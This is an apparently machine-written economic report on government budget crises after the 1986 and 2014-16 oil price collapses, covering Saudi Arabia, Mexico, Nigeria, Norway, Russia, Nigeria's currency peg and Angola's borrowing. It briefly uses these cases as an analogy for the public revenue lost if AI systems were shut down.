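# Fiscal and political crises when resource rents suddenly collapse

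## Resource rents and the oil price collapses of 1986 and 2014

Many governments fund much of their spending from oil sales. When the oil price falls steeply, their income soon falls too, but their salary, subsidy and debt obligations do not. Some of these falls were brief. In 2008 the price dropped from above $100 a barrel to below $40, but Fortune (2015) recounted that demand soon recovered. The falls of 1986 and 2014 lasted for years, so they are a better guide to what happens when a state loses income it has already committed.

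### Rents and what governments do with them

A resource rent is the amount by which a resource's price exceeds the full cost of producing it, including a normal return on capital. Nearly the whole price of Saudi crude was rent in September 1985, when a barrel sold for $28 and cost less than 50 cents to produce, according to a Wall Street economist's estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Drop Price of Oil, Report Says*.

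A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents and little from taxing its residents. The usual example is the Gulf monarchies, where oil and gas supply about 60% of government revenue, according to FXStreet's *Oil* (2025).

A buffer is a stock of financial assets that a government can sell or spend when revenue falls. The Gulf states held $881 billion in official reserves in 2013, and another $1.7 trillion in sovereign wealth funds and similar vehicles, according to *Fiscal Breakeven Oil Prices* (Clayton and Levi, 2015). Hard currency is money, such as dollars, that foreigners accept and the government cannot print. Nigeria can print naira to pay its teachers, but it needs dollars to pay for imported wheat.

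Spending is procyclical when it rises in booms and has to shrink in busts. Saudi government spending has historically tended to rise with the oil price, as the economist Tim Callen observed in *The Breakeven Oil Price Is a Poor Guide...*

Instead of saving a whole windfall in a buffer, governments put much of it into commitments that outlast the boom. A ministry that hires 100,000 clerks and teachers in a good year takes on their salaries for decades, and dismissing them turns whole families against the government. Fuel subsidies are hard to cut because households get used to cheap petrol and all notice when the price doubles. Clayton and Levi point out that cash-strapped exporters who slashed these subsidies have often set off social or political instability. Debt service is contractual, and a government that misses a payment loses access to new loans just when it needs them. A rentier state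 also has few taxes it can raise to replace the lost rents, and often lacks a large administration to collect them.

The energy economist Morris Adelman thought that many governments in the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) behaved like "highly leveraged, undiversified corporations" that had promised away most of their income in advance. In *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse*, Gately (1986) cited this view as a reason these governments cared much more about this year's revenue than the next decade's.

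### The fiscal breakeven price

The fiscal breakeven price is the oil price at which a government's budget balances. If the state keeps the whole price of every barrel, the formula is:

*fiscal breakeven price = (spending − non-oil revenue) ÷ barrels sold*

If a government spends $80 billion a year, raises $20 billion from sources other than oil and sells 1 billion barrels of oil, then oil has to bring in the remaining $60 billion. The breakeven price is therefore $60 a barrel, and each dollar below that adds $1 billion to the deficit. At $30 a barrel, the deficit is $30 billion, or three-eighths of the government's spending.

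Few states keep the whole oil price, since companies and production costs take a share. A government that would break even at $60 a barrel if it kept the whole price would need $75 if it kept only 80 cents of each dollar. The breakeven price also depends on output. If the same government kept the whole price but cut sales by a tenth in the hope of pushing the price up, its breakeven price would rise from $60 to about $67, a circularity that Callen likens to a dog chasing its tail. Because spending tends to rise with the oil price, the breakeven price climbs during booms, so a price that once produced a surplus later produces a deficit.

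The fiscal breakeven oil price varies widely between countries. In July 2025, S&P Global (2025) put it at $42 a barrel for the United Arab Emirates, $93 for Saudi Arabia and $117 for Gabon. When the market price is below the breakeven price, the government runs a deficit. Whether that deficit becomes a crisis depends on the government's buffers and its ability to borrow, and analysts who overlooked this were badly wrong in 2014.

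### 1986

Crude oil peaked near $37 a barrel in 1980, after the Iranian revolution and then the Iran-Iraq war cut supply. Adjusted for inflation, that was more than five times the 1970 price. Figures for these years differ by a few dollars depending on the grade of crude and whether official or spot prices are used.

High oil prices slowly reduced demand and increased supply from outside OPEC. Gately's estimates for West Germany imply that a 10% rise in the oil price cut consumption by only 2% in the first year, but by 10% in the long run, as people replaced cars, boilers and power stations. For the United States the figures were 0.5% and 3.7%. Much of the response to the price increases of the 1970s therefore came in the early 1980s, together with a recession, and world demand fell by about a tenth between 1979 and 1983. Companies had already invested in the North Sea, Mexico and many smaller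 fields while prices were rising, and they kept pumping when prices slipped. By 1985 non-OPEC output was 15% above its 1980 level.

OPEC set a price and supplied whatever demand other producers left over, so its members bore the whole adjustment. Demand for their oil fell from 30 million barrels a day to below 20 million between 1980 and 1982. Saudi Arabia took the largest share of the cuts as the "swing producer", varying its output to hold the price. Its production fell from 10.3 million barrels a day in the last quarter of 1980 to 2.5 million in the third quarter of 1985, according to figures that the economist James Griffin published alongside Gately's paper. A CIA report from 1985 found 12 of the 13 members producing at or above their quotas, and several sold below the official price. The Saudis kept to that price and lost their customers. Their revenue had dropped by 75% in four years,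 according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Saudis, tired of being fall guys, get serious about oil price war*. The cuts also failed to hold the price, which fell by nearly 40% in real terms between 1981 and 1985.

In the autumn of 1985 Saudi Arabia gave up its role as swing producer. It signed "netback" contracts with Exxon, Texaco and Mobil, which tied the price of its crude to the eventual sale price of the refined products. According to World Oil's *Boom to bust*, these contracts guaranteed the refiner's margin and left the producer with the risk of a falling price. This gave refiners a strong incentive to take more oil. Other OPEC countries also signed netback deals, and by the middle of 1986 the cartel was producing about 4 million barrels a day more than in August 1985, with more than half of the increase coming from Saudi Arabia.

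The oil price fell from about $28 a barrel at the end of 1985 to $12 in July 1986, with some quotations below $10. Gately's simulations suggest why Saudi Arabia could withstand the fall. In them, Saudi Arabia and its closest Gulf allies earned about as much revenue in 1986 at $18 a barrel as at $26, because they sold much more oil. Their losses became heavy, at almost 20%, only when the price approached $10. Exporters without spare capacity could not offset lower prices by selling more.

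How much the Saudi decision contributed to the fall is less certain than most accounts suggest. Robert Pindyck, discussing Gately's paper, doubted that an extra 3 million barrels a day from the Gulf producers could by itself halve the price. He also pointed to a warm North American winter, disappointing economic growth and weak energy use in poorer countries. These factors probably deepened the fall, but its timing is hard to explain without the Saudi reversal.

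Oil prices stayed low for years. American crude was back at about $13 in October 1988, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Saudis Won't Cut Production; Oil Prices Skid*, and apart from a spike when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, prices rose only gradually until 2000. According to Clayton and Levi, they did not regain their earlier highs in real terms until 2005. The slump lasted mainly because of the fields that high prices had paid for. An analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations explains that these fields cost very little to run once built, so prices had to stay low for several years before production outside OPEC shrank.

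Hardly any forecaster had expected the 1986 price collapse. In 1980 and 1981 Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum compared ten leading models of the oil market under twelve sets of assumptions, and none of the results showed oil cheaper in 2000 than in 1980. Only three models projected any price decline by 1985, and each projected less than half the actual decline. Demand was easier to predict. Gately showed that equations fitted to data up to 1982, given actual growth and prices, would have predicted 1985 consumption in six large economies almost exactly. The modellers missed the growth of non-OPEC supply and could not represent a political decision by the Saudi government. Gately estimated that an unexpected shortfall of 3 or 4 million barrels a day in demand for OPEC oil was enough to bring on that decision, because so much of the shortfall fell on Saudi Arabia.

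As late as September 1985, after newspapers had reported on the netback contracts, one analyst told the Los Angeles Times that the Saudis might never use them. Gately, writing after the crash, thought the price could return to its 1985 level within one to five years and to its 1980 level within five to ten, perhaps longer.

### 2014 to 2016

From early 2011 to the middle of 2014 oil averaged about $105 a barrel and moved little. *The Great Plunge in Oil Prices* (Baffes, Kose and colleagues, 2015) traces the fall that followed to a build-up of supply much like that of the early 1980s. High prices and low interest rates had made it profitable to extract oil from shale by drilling horizontally and fracturing the rock with high-pressure fluid. Shale and other unconventional sources added about 6 million barrels a day to the world market between 2004 and 2014, as much as the North Sea and the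 Gulf of Mexico had added between 1973 and 1983. Fears of war in the Middle East and OPEC's pricing policy held the price up for a while. Then Libya raised its output despite its internal conflict, Iraq kept pumping while the Islamic State held part of the country, and growth in the emerging economies again fell short of expectations.

In 2014 OPEC had to choose, as Saudi Arabia had alone in 1985, between supporting the oil price and protecting its market share, which it was losing to American shale companies. In November its members left their production level at 30 million barrels a day, and traders understood that nobody would cut output to support the price. Oil fell from $106 a barrel in June 2014 to $44 in January 2015.

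A second fall followed later in 2015. The World Bank attributes the first drop mainly to supply and says weakening demand played a larger part from mid-2015. Oil fell below $30 a barrel in early 2016, its lowest point, about 70% below its mid-2014 level. The whole decline took about twenty months, compared with roughly seven in 1986, although more than half of it came in the first seven months.

Shale gave some reason to expect a quicker recovery than in the 1980s, because a shale well runs dry within a few years and output should drop soon after drilling stops. American companies idled almost a quarter of their rigs between October 2014 and the end of January 2015, but they also learned to drill more cheaply, and shale became profitable at much lower prices. Stocker, Baffes and colleagues (2018), in *The 2014-16 oil price collapse in retrospect*, judged a return to the prices of the early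 2010s unlikely. Prices did pass $100 a barrel in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, but Brent crude, the international benchmark, averaged about $80 in 2024 and $72 in the first half of 2025.

The 2014 collapse, unlike that of 1986, followed a public warning. In June 2013 Paul Stevens of the London think tank Chatham House predicted a crash like that of 1986, as Evans (2013) reported in *Replay of 1986 price collapse looms warns Chatham House*. The National replied that year with *Thanks to stronger oil demand 2013 will not mirror 1986*. Demand was stronger than in the early 1980s, but the price still collapsed in 2014.

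Many analysts were also confident because they expected Gulf governments to cut output before letting the oil price fall below their fiscal breakeven prices. Those breakevens had risen as governments made expensive promises to their citizens, especially during the Arab uprisings of 2011. Clayton and Levi found versions of this argument at the International Energy Agency in 2011, in a World Bank paper of 2013, and among bankers and oil executives. But most exporters cannot move the world price, so one that cuts output alone sells fewer barrels and ends up with a larger deficit. Saudi Arabia can move the price, but it had the buffers to run deficits for years and valued its market share more than a balanced budget.

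In both collapses, governments had already committed to spending a large income and then lost much of it within months. The two cases are therefore useful for thinking about a sudden loss of AI-derived revenue, the public revenue that would disappear if AI systems stopped running.

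## How falling oil sales and prices emptied budgets in the 1980s

When the oil price halves, a government that depends on oil rents usually loses more than half of its oil revenue, because the cost of producing a barrel does not fall with the price and the whole fall comes out of the rent. Saudi Arabia's heaviest losses came before the 1986 crash, while the price was still fairly high, because it was selling far fewer barrels.

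### From the oil market to the budget

A government's oil revenue is its share of the rent on each barrel, multiplied by the number of barrels:

*oil revenue = state's share × (price − cost) × barrels sold*

If a barrel costs $5 to produce and its price falls from $27 to $14, close to the change between 1985 and 1986, the price drops by 48% but the rent drops from $22 to $9, or by 59%. The percentage loss is larger when production costs are higher. In *Cheap Oil!*, a Time article from April 1986, Koepp put these costs below $5 a barrel in the Gulf and at $12 or more for many American wells. At a cost of $12, the same price fall removes 87% of the rent.

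The effect on the budget depends on how much of the government's revenue comes from oil. If oil provided $70 of every $100 the government collected, a 59% fall in rent reduces that $70 to $29. With the other $30 unchanged, total revenue falls by 41%, to $59. A government that had balanced its budget must now close a gap equal to 41% of its spending by borrowing, drawing on its savings or cutting spending.

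Lower sales reduce revenue through the same formula. A government that sells half as many barrels at $27 loses half its oil revenue. If the price also falls to $14, it loses 80%.

The gap often grows after the first loss. Importers pay less in customs duty when the country has fewer dollars to spend, and contractors who depended on government projects pay less tax. This is a second-round loss, meaning further revenue lost because the economy shrinks and asset prices fall. If the other $30 in the example drops by a fifth, the total loss rises from 41% to 47%. The government's commitments stay the same, except that interest on its dollar debts falls if interest rates do.

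Devaluation narrows the budget gap for a government that pays its salaries in local currency, because each dollar of oil revenue then converts into more of that currency. The CIA's *International Economic & Energy Weekly* (1986), a secret briefing from January of that year, estimated that if oil fell from $26.50 to $20 a barrel and the pound lost 20% of its value, the British Treasury would lose almost no oil tax revenue in pounds. After such a devaluation, $20 buys as many pounds as $25 did before.

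In the example with a $5 cost, the dollar would have to become 2.4 times as expensive in local currency to restore the lost oil revenue. Imports would also cost 2.4 times as much, so teachers and soldiers would receive their full salaries but could buy much less with them. Devaluation raises the local-currency cost of dollar debts by the same proportion and brings in no extra dollars from oil. It therefore helps a government with a large local wage bill much more than one that owes most of its oil income to foreign banks.

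### Saudi Arabia lost its sales first

Saudi oil revenue fell 78%, from $119 billion in 1981 to $26 billion in 1985, according to *Old Money*, GlobalCapital's column on financial history. Other accounts differ slightly. The Los Angeles Times' *With Oil Income Slashed, Saudis Also Drill a Deficit* puts 1981 revenue at $113.2 billion, and Koepp reports a fall from $113 billion to $28 billion. *The Woeful State of Saudi Finances*, from the Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs, puts oil export revenue at $111 billion in 1981 and already down to $45 billion in 1983.

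Multiplying price by volume gives a rough check on these figures. Saudi Arabia produced about 9.8 million barrels a day in 1981, worth $114 billion a year at $32 a barrel before subtracting domestic use, so the figures of $111 billion to $113 billion look more likely than $119 billion. In 1985, crude exports of 2.2 million barrels a day at $28 would have earned about $22 billion, and sales of refined products could account for most of the rest. On any of these figures, the government lost at least three-quarters of its oil revenue in four years.

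The official accounts also show a decline, but they cover all revenue, so the exact oil figure remains uncertain. The Saudi Arabian Monetary Agency (SAMA), the central bank, reported that revenue fell by 22.5% to 190.8 billion riyals ($55.3 billion) in the year to April 1984, according to the Middle East Economic Survey (MEES), an oil industry newsletter. MEES noted that this caused the first actual deficit since 1977/78. Revenue fell again the following year, to 171.5 billion riyals, a figure that MEES's *Financial and Banking News* reported as an upward revision.

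Most of Saudi Arabia's loss of oil revenue came from falling export volume. The Library of Congress study *Saudi Arabia* shows crude exports falling 76%, from about 9.2 million barrels a day in 1980 to below 2.2 million in 1985. Over roughly the same period, the price fell from about $32 to $28 a barrel, which would have cut revenue by only about an eighth if exports had held steady.

In the price crash of 1986, the average price halved to $14, but the Saudis made up for part of the fall by raising output from 3.3 million barrels a day to 4.9 million. The Los Angeles Times put oil income at $18 billion to $19 billion in both 1986 and 1987, about a third below Koepp's figure for 1985 and a sixth of the 1981 peak. The earlier fall in sales had reduced the kingdom's annual income by several times as much as the crash did.

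The lost sales are a closer parallel to an AI shutdown than the price crash is. After a price fall, an exporter still earns something on each barrel it sells and may be able to sell more. A barrel left in the ground earns nothing that year. A government that ordered most advanced AI systems to stop would lose revenue as it would from unsold oil, because companies could no longer sell the services those systems provided, leaving no sales or profits from them to tax.

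The parallel has limits, since Saudi Arabia kept almost a quarter of its crude exports, lost the rest over several years and could reverse the loss by pumping more. By the CIA's account, it chose to do so in 1985 because this was the "most palatable option" as its deficits grew and its financial reserves shrank. Even with very large buffers, the government stopped accepting lower exports after several years, although its quarrel with the rest of OPEC also contributed to the decision.

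### How the Saudi government paid its bills

The government began by spending its savings. The deficit was 32.4 billion riyals ($9.4 billion) in 1983/84 and 50 billion riyals ($13.7 billion) in 1985/86. MEES's *Financial and Banking News* calculated that deficits over four fiscal years had reached $47.4 billion by the end of 1986. The largest was $16.7 billion, in the last ten months of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). Before publishing a budget for 1987, the government twice admitted that it could not calculate its income because the oil market was so unstable, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported.

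Outside estimates of these deficits could be badly wrong. In January 1986 the CIA estimated that the Saudi deficit for 1985/86 was approaching $25 billion, nearly twice what SAMA later reported. Part of such a gap may come from spending that the official accounts leave out. The Los Angeles Times estimated that foreign aid, royal family expenses and arms purchases outside the budget could easily reach $10 billion in 1988, enough to double that year's official deficit.

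Saudi Arabia's budgeted spending fell 59%, from $91.4 billion in 1982/83 to $37.6 billion in 1988. The government cut selectively, and capital spending dropped 98% from its peak to its lowest point, according to MEED's *Tough decisions ahead for Saudi spending plans*. This was easier because many large projects were already complete and others could wait. Contractors were affected early. An article by MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, found that total spending in one four-month period was only 10% lower in real terms than a year before, but businessmen complained that the money was not reaching them.

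Saudi aid to poorer Arab countries fell from over $7 billion a year to less than $2 billion, and the official military budget fell from $18–19 billion to $14 billion, according to the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs (1995). The Center found that the government had hardly touched subsidies, civil service salaries and other spending that affected citizens. This is slightly overstated, since direct subsidies to electricity companies fell from 2.75 billion riyals in 1984/85 to 210 million in 1989, according to the Library of Congress study. The CIA also thought that the 1985/86 cuts, unlike earlier ones, directly affected Saudi citizens as well as foreign workers and companies. Still, the government generally first cut payments to foreigners and spending on things it had not yet built.

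Saudi Arabia found it almost impossible to impose new taxes. An income tax on Saudis would have raised awkward questions about political representation, and collecting it might have cost more than it brought in. King Fahd proposed an income tax on foreign workers instead but withdrew it after a public outcry. The state kept hiring most Saudi graduates who needed jobs until the end of 1987, when the king announced higher import duties and a freeze on hiring and promotions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudi Arabia Will Borrow to Finance Budget*.

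Years later the Saudi government was still reluctant to charge its citizens more. According to an International Monetary Fund (IMF) report quoted in MERIP's *The Saudi Economy* (1993), the authorities believed that "political and social considerations precluded a reduction in subsidies" or higher fees.

The reserves that made this possible were smaller than they looked. In October 1987 a British diplomatic report, now in the archive of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, put Saudi reserves at $95 billion to $105 billion at the start of the year. The government was using up about $16 billion a year, so they would last around six years, though an official at SAMA privately claimed seven. The same month MEES claimed that usable reserves were below $30 billion, which would last less than two years. Much of the gap between these estimates probably comes from loans, which the government could not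 spend until they were repaid. According to the CIA, the illiquid Saudi assets were loans to poorer countries and large credits to Iraq, which was at war with Iran and unlikely to repay soon.

The central bank lost hard currency even when the government paid its bills in riyals. Contractors spent much of their income on imports, and foreign workers sent wages home, so both exchanged riyals for dollars. *Declining Foreign Exchange Reserves and Iraq's Invasion of Kuwait, 1983–1993*, a chapter in a history of the central bank, SAMA, describes a rule of thumb called the "90 percent solution", which held that foreign exchange outflows matched the government spending not covered by local taxes. A budget deficit therefore led fairly quickly to a loss of dollars.

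The Saudi government's 1988 budget authorised up to 30 billion riyals ($8 billion) of bonds, its first borrowing in 25 years, and planned to take $2.1 billion from reserves, down from the $14.1 billion planned for 1987, according to MEES's *Saudi Arabia Will Borrow to Finance Reduced 1988 Deficit* (1988). Local banks and public funds bought the debt. The kingdom had almost no debt when the crisis began, so it could still borrow after poorer exporters had exhausted their ability to do so.

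Devaluation helped only a little. The exchange rates in these accounts imply that the riyal lost about 8% of its dollar value between 1983/84 and the end of 1987. The dollar was also falling against the currencies of countries that exported to Saudi Arabia, so each dollar from oil bought less.

The cuts weakened the rest of the economy. Construction shrank by 8.5% a year between 1985 and 1990. After the crash, many private companies went bankrupt, banks accumulated bad debts and wealthy Saudis moved money abroad. The government avoided a default and kept most of its promises to citizens, but according to Dawn, it did not run a budget surplus between 1982 and 2000.

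### Mexico and Nigeria had debts instead of buffers

Mexico earned about 70% of its foreign exchange from oil in 1985, The Economist's *Poorer oil-producing countries in strife* reported in February 1986. Oil's share of government revenue was different, but foreign exchange mattered more to Mexico than to Saudi Arabia because Mexico owed foreigners $97 billion. The CIA expected Mexico's 1986 oil receipts to about equal its debt payments that year.

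The CIA calculated that when Mexico exported a barrel of oil at $24, $8 covered costs, $10 paid for social programmes and $6 went towards the debt. At $18, nothing would remain for the debt, and if the government could find no new lenders, it would have to choose between its creditors and its social programmes. At $13, only $5 would be left after costs, half of what the social programmes needed. A 46% fall in the price, from $24 to $13, would therefore cut the surplus over costs by 69%.

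In January 1986 the CIA's worst case for Mexico was a crude price of $13 a barrel, equivalent to a world price of $15. In that case, the agency expected Mexico to lose about $6 billion in oil revenue over a year. It also expected cheaper oil to lower world interest rates, which would eventually save Mexico about $1.5 billion because much of its debt had floating rates. The world price averaged about $14 that year, closer to the CIA's worst case than to its milder one. The Economist similarly estimated a loss of about $6.2 billion at $15 a barrel, and $8.8 billion at $10.

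Mexico's foreign exchange reserves were so low that the government had stopped publishing them. Before the price fell, officials had expected to need $4 billion in new loans for the year, and The Economist thought the fall might double that amount. The government had already reduced food subsidies, and Koepp wrote that some families in Mexico City might no longer be able to afford meat and vegetables. The CIA expected the government to finance more of its spending at home, worsening inflation and encouraging Mexicans to move their money abroad. In July 1986 Mexico agreed a programme with the IMF.

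Nigeria owed much less, about $17 billion, but was in a more immediate crisis. The CIA estimated that at $15 a barrel, Nigeria would lose $6.4 billion of oil revenue in a year, almost as much as Mexico. Lower interest rates would save it only $0.3 billion, since they would apply to less of its debt. After offsetting gains, Nigeria's loss would be more than seven times its reserves, while Mexico's would be about equal to its reserves. The Economist thought Nigeria's reserves would run out within weeks even if oil stayed at $20.

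The Nigerian government had already limited its debt payments to a fixed share of export earnings, which saved some of its dollars at its creditors' expense. It had also rejected an IMF loan in late 1985 after a public debate. In 1986 it adopted its own adjustment programme and let the naira fall sharply in September, so that each dollar from oil brought in more naira for the budget, though this also made imports more expensive for Nigerians.

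These losses are estimates from early 1986 that assume roughly unchanged exports, not records of either country's budget. Still, they show why two governments facing similar losses could be in such different positions. In another example, the CIA expected Indonesia to lose as much oil revenue as Mexico at $15 a barrel, and the net loss was about 125% of its reserves, but until then few had considered Indonesia financially troubled.

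### Norway could tax something else

Norway also had a large oil industry, which supplied almost 30% of its goods exports, but oil provided only about 16% of the central government's revenue. Most of the rest came from ordinary taxes on a rich economy. Even losing all its oil revenue would have reduced the government's income by a smaller share than the 41% in the worked example.

The Norwegian state was still exposed because it taxed additional oil income at about 85%, so it absorbed most of the gain or loss when the price changed. The CIA estimated that a fall from $26.50 to $15 a barrel would cost the Norwegian government about $1.9 billion a year and probably cause its first budget deficit in more than a decade. It expected economic growth to slow from 3% to about 1.5%, and saw only a small chance of a currency crisis.

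A weaker krone did not threaten Norway the way a weaker peso threatened Mexico, because it would raise the local value of oil taxes and the government did not depend on oil dollars to satisfy foreign banks. Britain depended on oil even less, getting about 7% of government revenue from it. The CIA thought that if oil fell to $20 a barrel, the main casualty in Britain would be a planned tax cut.

The table uses the closest available measures. The Saudi deficit comes from an official budget, while the losses and gaps for Mexico, Nigeria and Norway are forecasts from January 1986.

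| Case | Reliance on oil | Loss | Resulting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, price falls from $27 to $14 | 70% of revenue | 59% of oil revenue, 41% of all revenue | 41% of spending, if the budget had balanced |
| Saudi Arabia, 1981 to 1987 | 56% of revenue in the 1987 budget, after the fall | About 84% of oil income | Planned 1987 deficit of about $14 billion, or 31% of spending |
| Mexico, its crude at $13 | About 70% of foreign exchange | About $6 billion a year, or 69% of the surplus over costs on each barrel | External financing gap of $9 billion even at $18 |
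| Nigeria, world price at $15 | Relied on oil to pay its foreign debt | $6.4 billion a year, or about 43% of oil export income | Net loss of more than seven times its reserves |
| Norway, world price at $15 | 16% of revenue | About $1.9 billion a year, and at most 16% of revenue if all oil income vanished | Probably the first deficit in over a decade |

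## How governments covered the gap after 2014

A government that spends more than it collects has to find the difference somewhere. In any year,

*deficit = assets sold + net borrowing + money created + bills left unpaid*

Net borrowing is new loans minus repayments of old ones. The two sides always match if the deficit includes everything the government agreed to pay for that year, whether or not it has paid yet. Spending cuts, tax rises and devaluation do not appear on the right side because they change the size of the deficit.

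Each way of covering a deficit has a limit. Assets run out. Lenders charge more as debt grows and may eventually refuse to lend. Creating central bank money to pay for a deficit, which economists call monetization, pushes up prices, and Venezuela's government did it to the point of hyperinflation. When governments leave contractors unpaid, the contractors lay off workers and stop building.

After 2014 most oil exporters combined several of these methods. Sommer, Treviño and Hickey (2016) found in *Oil Exporters Learn to Live with Cheaper Oil* that most governments in the Middle East and Central Asia drew on their savings first, then cut spending heavily once they saw that oil would stay cheap.

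### Saudi Arabia's savings

Saudi Arabia's oil revenue fell from about 913 billion riyals in 2014 to about 445 billion in 2015. Total revenue fell by 41.5% to 608 billion riyals, according to Jadwa Investment's *Saudi Arabia's 2016 fiscal budget* (2015). Reports of the fall in oil revenue range from 51% to 60%, but the budget supports the lower figure. A figure near 60% would fit a comparison with 2012, when oil revenue peaked.

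The average oil price fell by 47%, from $96 a barrel in 2014 to $51 in 2015, according to *A Crude Shock* (Grigoli, Herman and Swiston, 2017). As in the 1980s, Saudi Arabia's oil revenue fell by more than the price, even though the kingdom was pumping a record 10.2 million barrels a day.

The Saudi government spent 975 billion riyals in 2015, 12% less than the year before. Its deficit was 367 billion riyals ($98 billion), or 15% of GDP. Wages, salaries and allowances cost 450 billion riyals, slightly more than all the oil revenue. The spending also included one-off payments the government made when King Salman took the throne in January.

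Saudi Arabia's public debt rose from 44 billion riyals to 142 billion in 2015, so borrowing covered a little over a quarter of the deficit. Savings must have covered most of the other 269 billion riyals ($72 billion). The central bank's foreign reserves fell by more than $72 billion, from about $730 billion at the end of 2014 to just over $610 billion a year later. Private demand for dollars also reduced the reserves, as it had in the 1980s.

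A simple formula shows how long a buffer lasts:

*years left = buffer ÷ yearly fall in the buffer*

Reserves of $610 billion that fall by $120 billion a year last about five years. The IMF similarly warned in October 2015 that Saudi Arabia would run out of money within five years unless it cut back, as McDowall and Torchia (2015) reported in *Saudi Arabia Plans Massive Budget Shakeup, Responding to Low Oil Prices*.

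The World Bank's *How is Saudi Arabia Reacting to Low Oil Prices?* estimated that the kingdom's reserves, which had fallen 20% to $587 billion by March 2016, would last only four more years. That estimate seems to treat the whole drop as one year's loss. But a 20% drop implies that reserves started at about $734 billion, close to their level at the end of 2014, so the drop took about fifteen months. At that pace, the remaining money would have lasted about five years.

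The formula can be too optimistic, because a government may get into trouble long before its reserves run out. Saudi Arabia has a currency peg, a fixed exchange rate that the central bank defends by selling reserves. Traders bet against a peg when they expect the reserves to run low. In late 2015 the riyal fell to its lowest level since 1999 in the forward market, where traders agree today on an exchange rate for a later date.

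The formula can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that nothing else changes. The World Bank expected a Saudi deficit of more than $118 billion in 2016, but the official figure was about $80 billion. The government also borrowed more, which slowed the loss of reserves. Reserves were still 1.85 trillion riyals ($493 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *Saudi deficits set to persist through 2029* (2026). Saudi Arabia therefore lost about as much of its reserves in 2015 as in the next ten years.

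### Saudi cuts, and one that did not last

Saudi Arabia's 2016 budget set spending at 840 billion riyals and raised domestic energy prices. Jadwa Investment estimated that energy subsidies had cost $61 billion in 2015, measured as the gap between Saudi and world prices. Most of this was income the state gave up by selling fuel cheaply, so higher prices brought in revenue as well as reducing waste.

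The price of high-grade petrol rose by 50%, though only to 24 US cents a litre. The World Bank listed increases of 67% for low-grade petrol and 79% for transport diesel. Households that used the most electricity and water paid up to 60% more. Investment was easier to cut than salaries, as it had been in the 1980s. Jadwa Investment estimated that the budget cut investment by 19% but let day-to-day spending rise by 5.6%.

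In September 2016 the Saudi government cut ministers' pay by a fifth and cancelled or suspended many of the bonuses and allowances that made up a large part of civil servants' income. King Salman restored the allowances seven months later, in April 2017.

Officials said they had reversed the allowance cuts because the budget had improved, with a first-quarter deficit less than half of what they had forecast. Oil had also recovered to about $50 a barrel. But the government still ran a deficit of more than 200 billion riyals in 2017, so the problem that had led to the cuts remained. The cuts were unpopular and had weakened consumer spending, which probably mattered at least as much to the decision as the improved budget.

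The Saudi government kept its energy price reforms and in January 2018 added a 5% value-added tax, although it had found taxing residents' spending almost impossible in the 1980s. Within days, the king returned some of the money to the people most likely to object by granting public employees an extra 1,000 riyals a month to help with the cost of living.

### Russia lets the rouble fall

Saudi Arabia kept its exchange rate fixed, so a 47% fall in the dollar price of oil was also a 47% fall in riyals. Russia's central bank spent nearly $30 billion in October 2014 trying to slow the rouble's decline. In November it let the rouble float, leaving buyers and sellers to set the exchange rate. A dollar cost about 38 roubles on average in 2014 and 61 in 2015.

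The table shows how this changed the value of a barrel in local currency, using average oil prices from Grigoli and colleagues and average official exchange rates for each year.

| Country | Local currency per dollar, 2014 | 2015 | Change in a barrel's local value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 3.75 riyals | 3.75 riyals | −47% |
| Nigeria | 159 naira | 192 naira | −36% |
| Angola | 98 kwanzas | 120 kwanzas | −36% |
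| Russia | 38 roubles | 61 roubles | −16% |

Devaluation closed much of the gap in Russia's budget because the government paid salaries and pensions in roubles. But consumer prices were about 15% higher in 2015 than in 2014, and the inflation-adjusted rouble value of a barrel of oil fell by about 27%.

Sommer and colleagues observed that devaluation gives a budget lasting gains only if public wages do not rise along with the exchange rate. Russia held down its payments in this way, raising most pensions by only 4% in early 2016, although prices had risen by almost 13% during 2015.

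After the float, the rouble fell so fast in December 2014 that Russia's central bank raised its main interest rate to 17% in the middle of the night. Companies with dollar debts now owed far more in roubles. Western sanctions had also cut many Russian companies off from foreign loans, so it is hard to know how much of the 2015 recession was caused by the fall in oil prices.

Russia also drew down its Reserve Fund, which held past oil income for the budget, from about $88 billion at the end of 2014 to $16 billion two years later. The government then adopted a rule under which it based spending on an oil price of $40 a barrel and saved any income above that. Wheeler, Baffes and colleagues (2020), in *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, noted that these savings helped Russia support its economy during the pandemic.

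### Nigeria defends the naira

Nigeria devalued the naira slightly in late 2014 and early 2015, then held it just below 200 to the dollar until June 2016. The central bank did not have enough dollars to meet demand at that price, so it rationed them. In June 2015 it barred importers of 41 categories of goods, including rice and cement, from buying dollars at the official rate. By early 2016 a dollar cost more than 300 naira on the black market.

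The peg hurt the budget as well as importers. At the official rate of 200 naira to the dollar, the government received 200 billion naira for $1 billion of oil income that was worth at least 300 billion at the street rate. It was in effect giving at least a third of the naira value of that income to whoever managed to buy dollars at the official rate. Those buyers could resell the dollars at a profit, while factories that couldn't get them ran short of imported materials. Foreign investors stayed away because they expected a devaluation and were not sure they could get their money out.

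Saudi Arabia could defend its peg because it had over $600 billion of reserves for about 30 million people, or roughly $20,000 each. Nigeria had less than $30 billion for more than 180 million people, or about $150 each. With so few dollars to sell, Nigeria's central bank could only ration them or slow the naira's fall.

In June 2016 Nigeria announced that it would let the naira float, and the currency dropped to about 280 to the dollar on the first day. But the central bank soon resumed control and held the official rate near 305, while the street rate approached 500 early the next year. The gap narrowed only after April 2017, when the bank opened a separate market where investors and exporters could trade dollars closer to the street rate.

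Nigeria's economy shrank in 2016 for the first time in about 25 years. The shortage of dollars contributed, but militants also attacked pipelines in the Niger Delta that year, so Nigeria sold less oil while the price was low.

The Nigerian government also borrowed directly from its central bank, a practice known as monetization. Nigerian law caps this borrowing at 5% of the previous year's revenue, but the government went well beyond the cap. Such a limit is weak when the government has salaries to pay and the central bank is unwilling to refuse.

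### Angola borrows and delays

Angola borrowed heavily. Its public debt rose from about 40% of GDP in 2014 to more than 70% in 2016. In November 2015 it sold its first large dollar bond to international investors, raising $1.5 billion at 9.5% interest, or more than $140 million a year.

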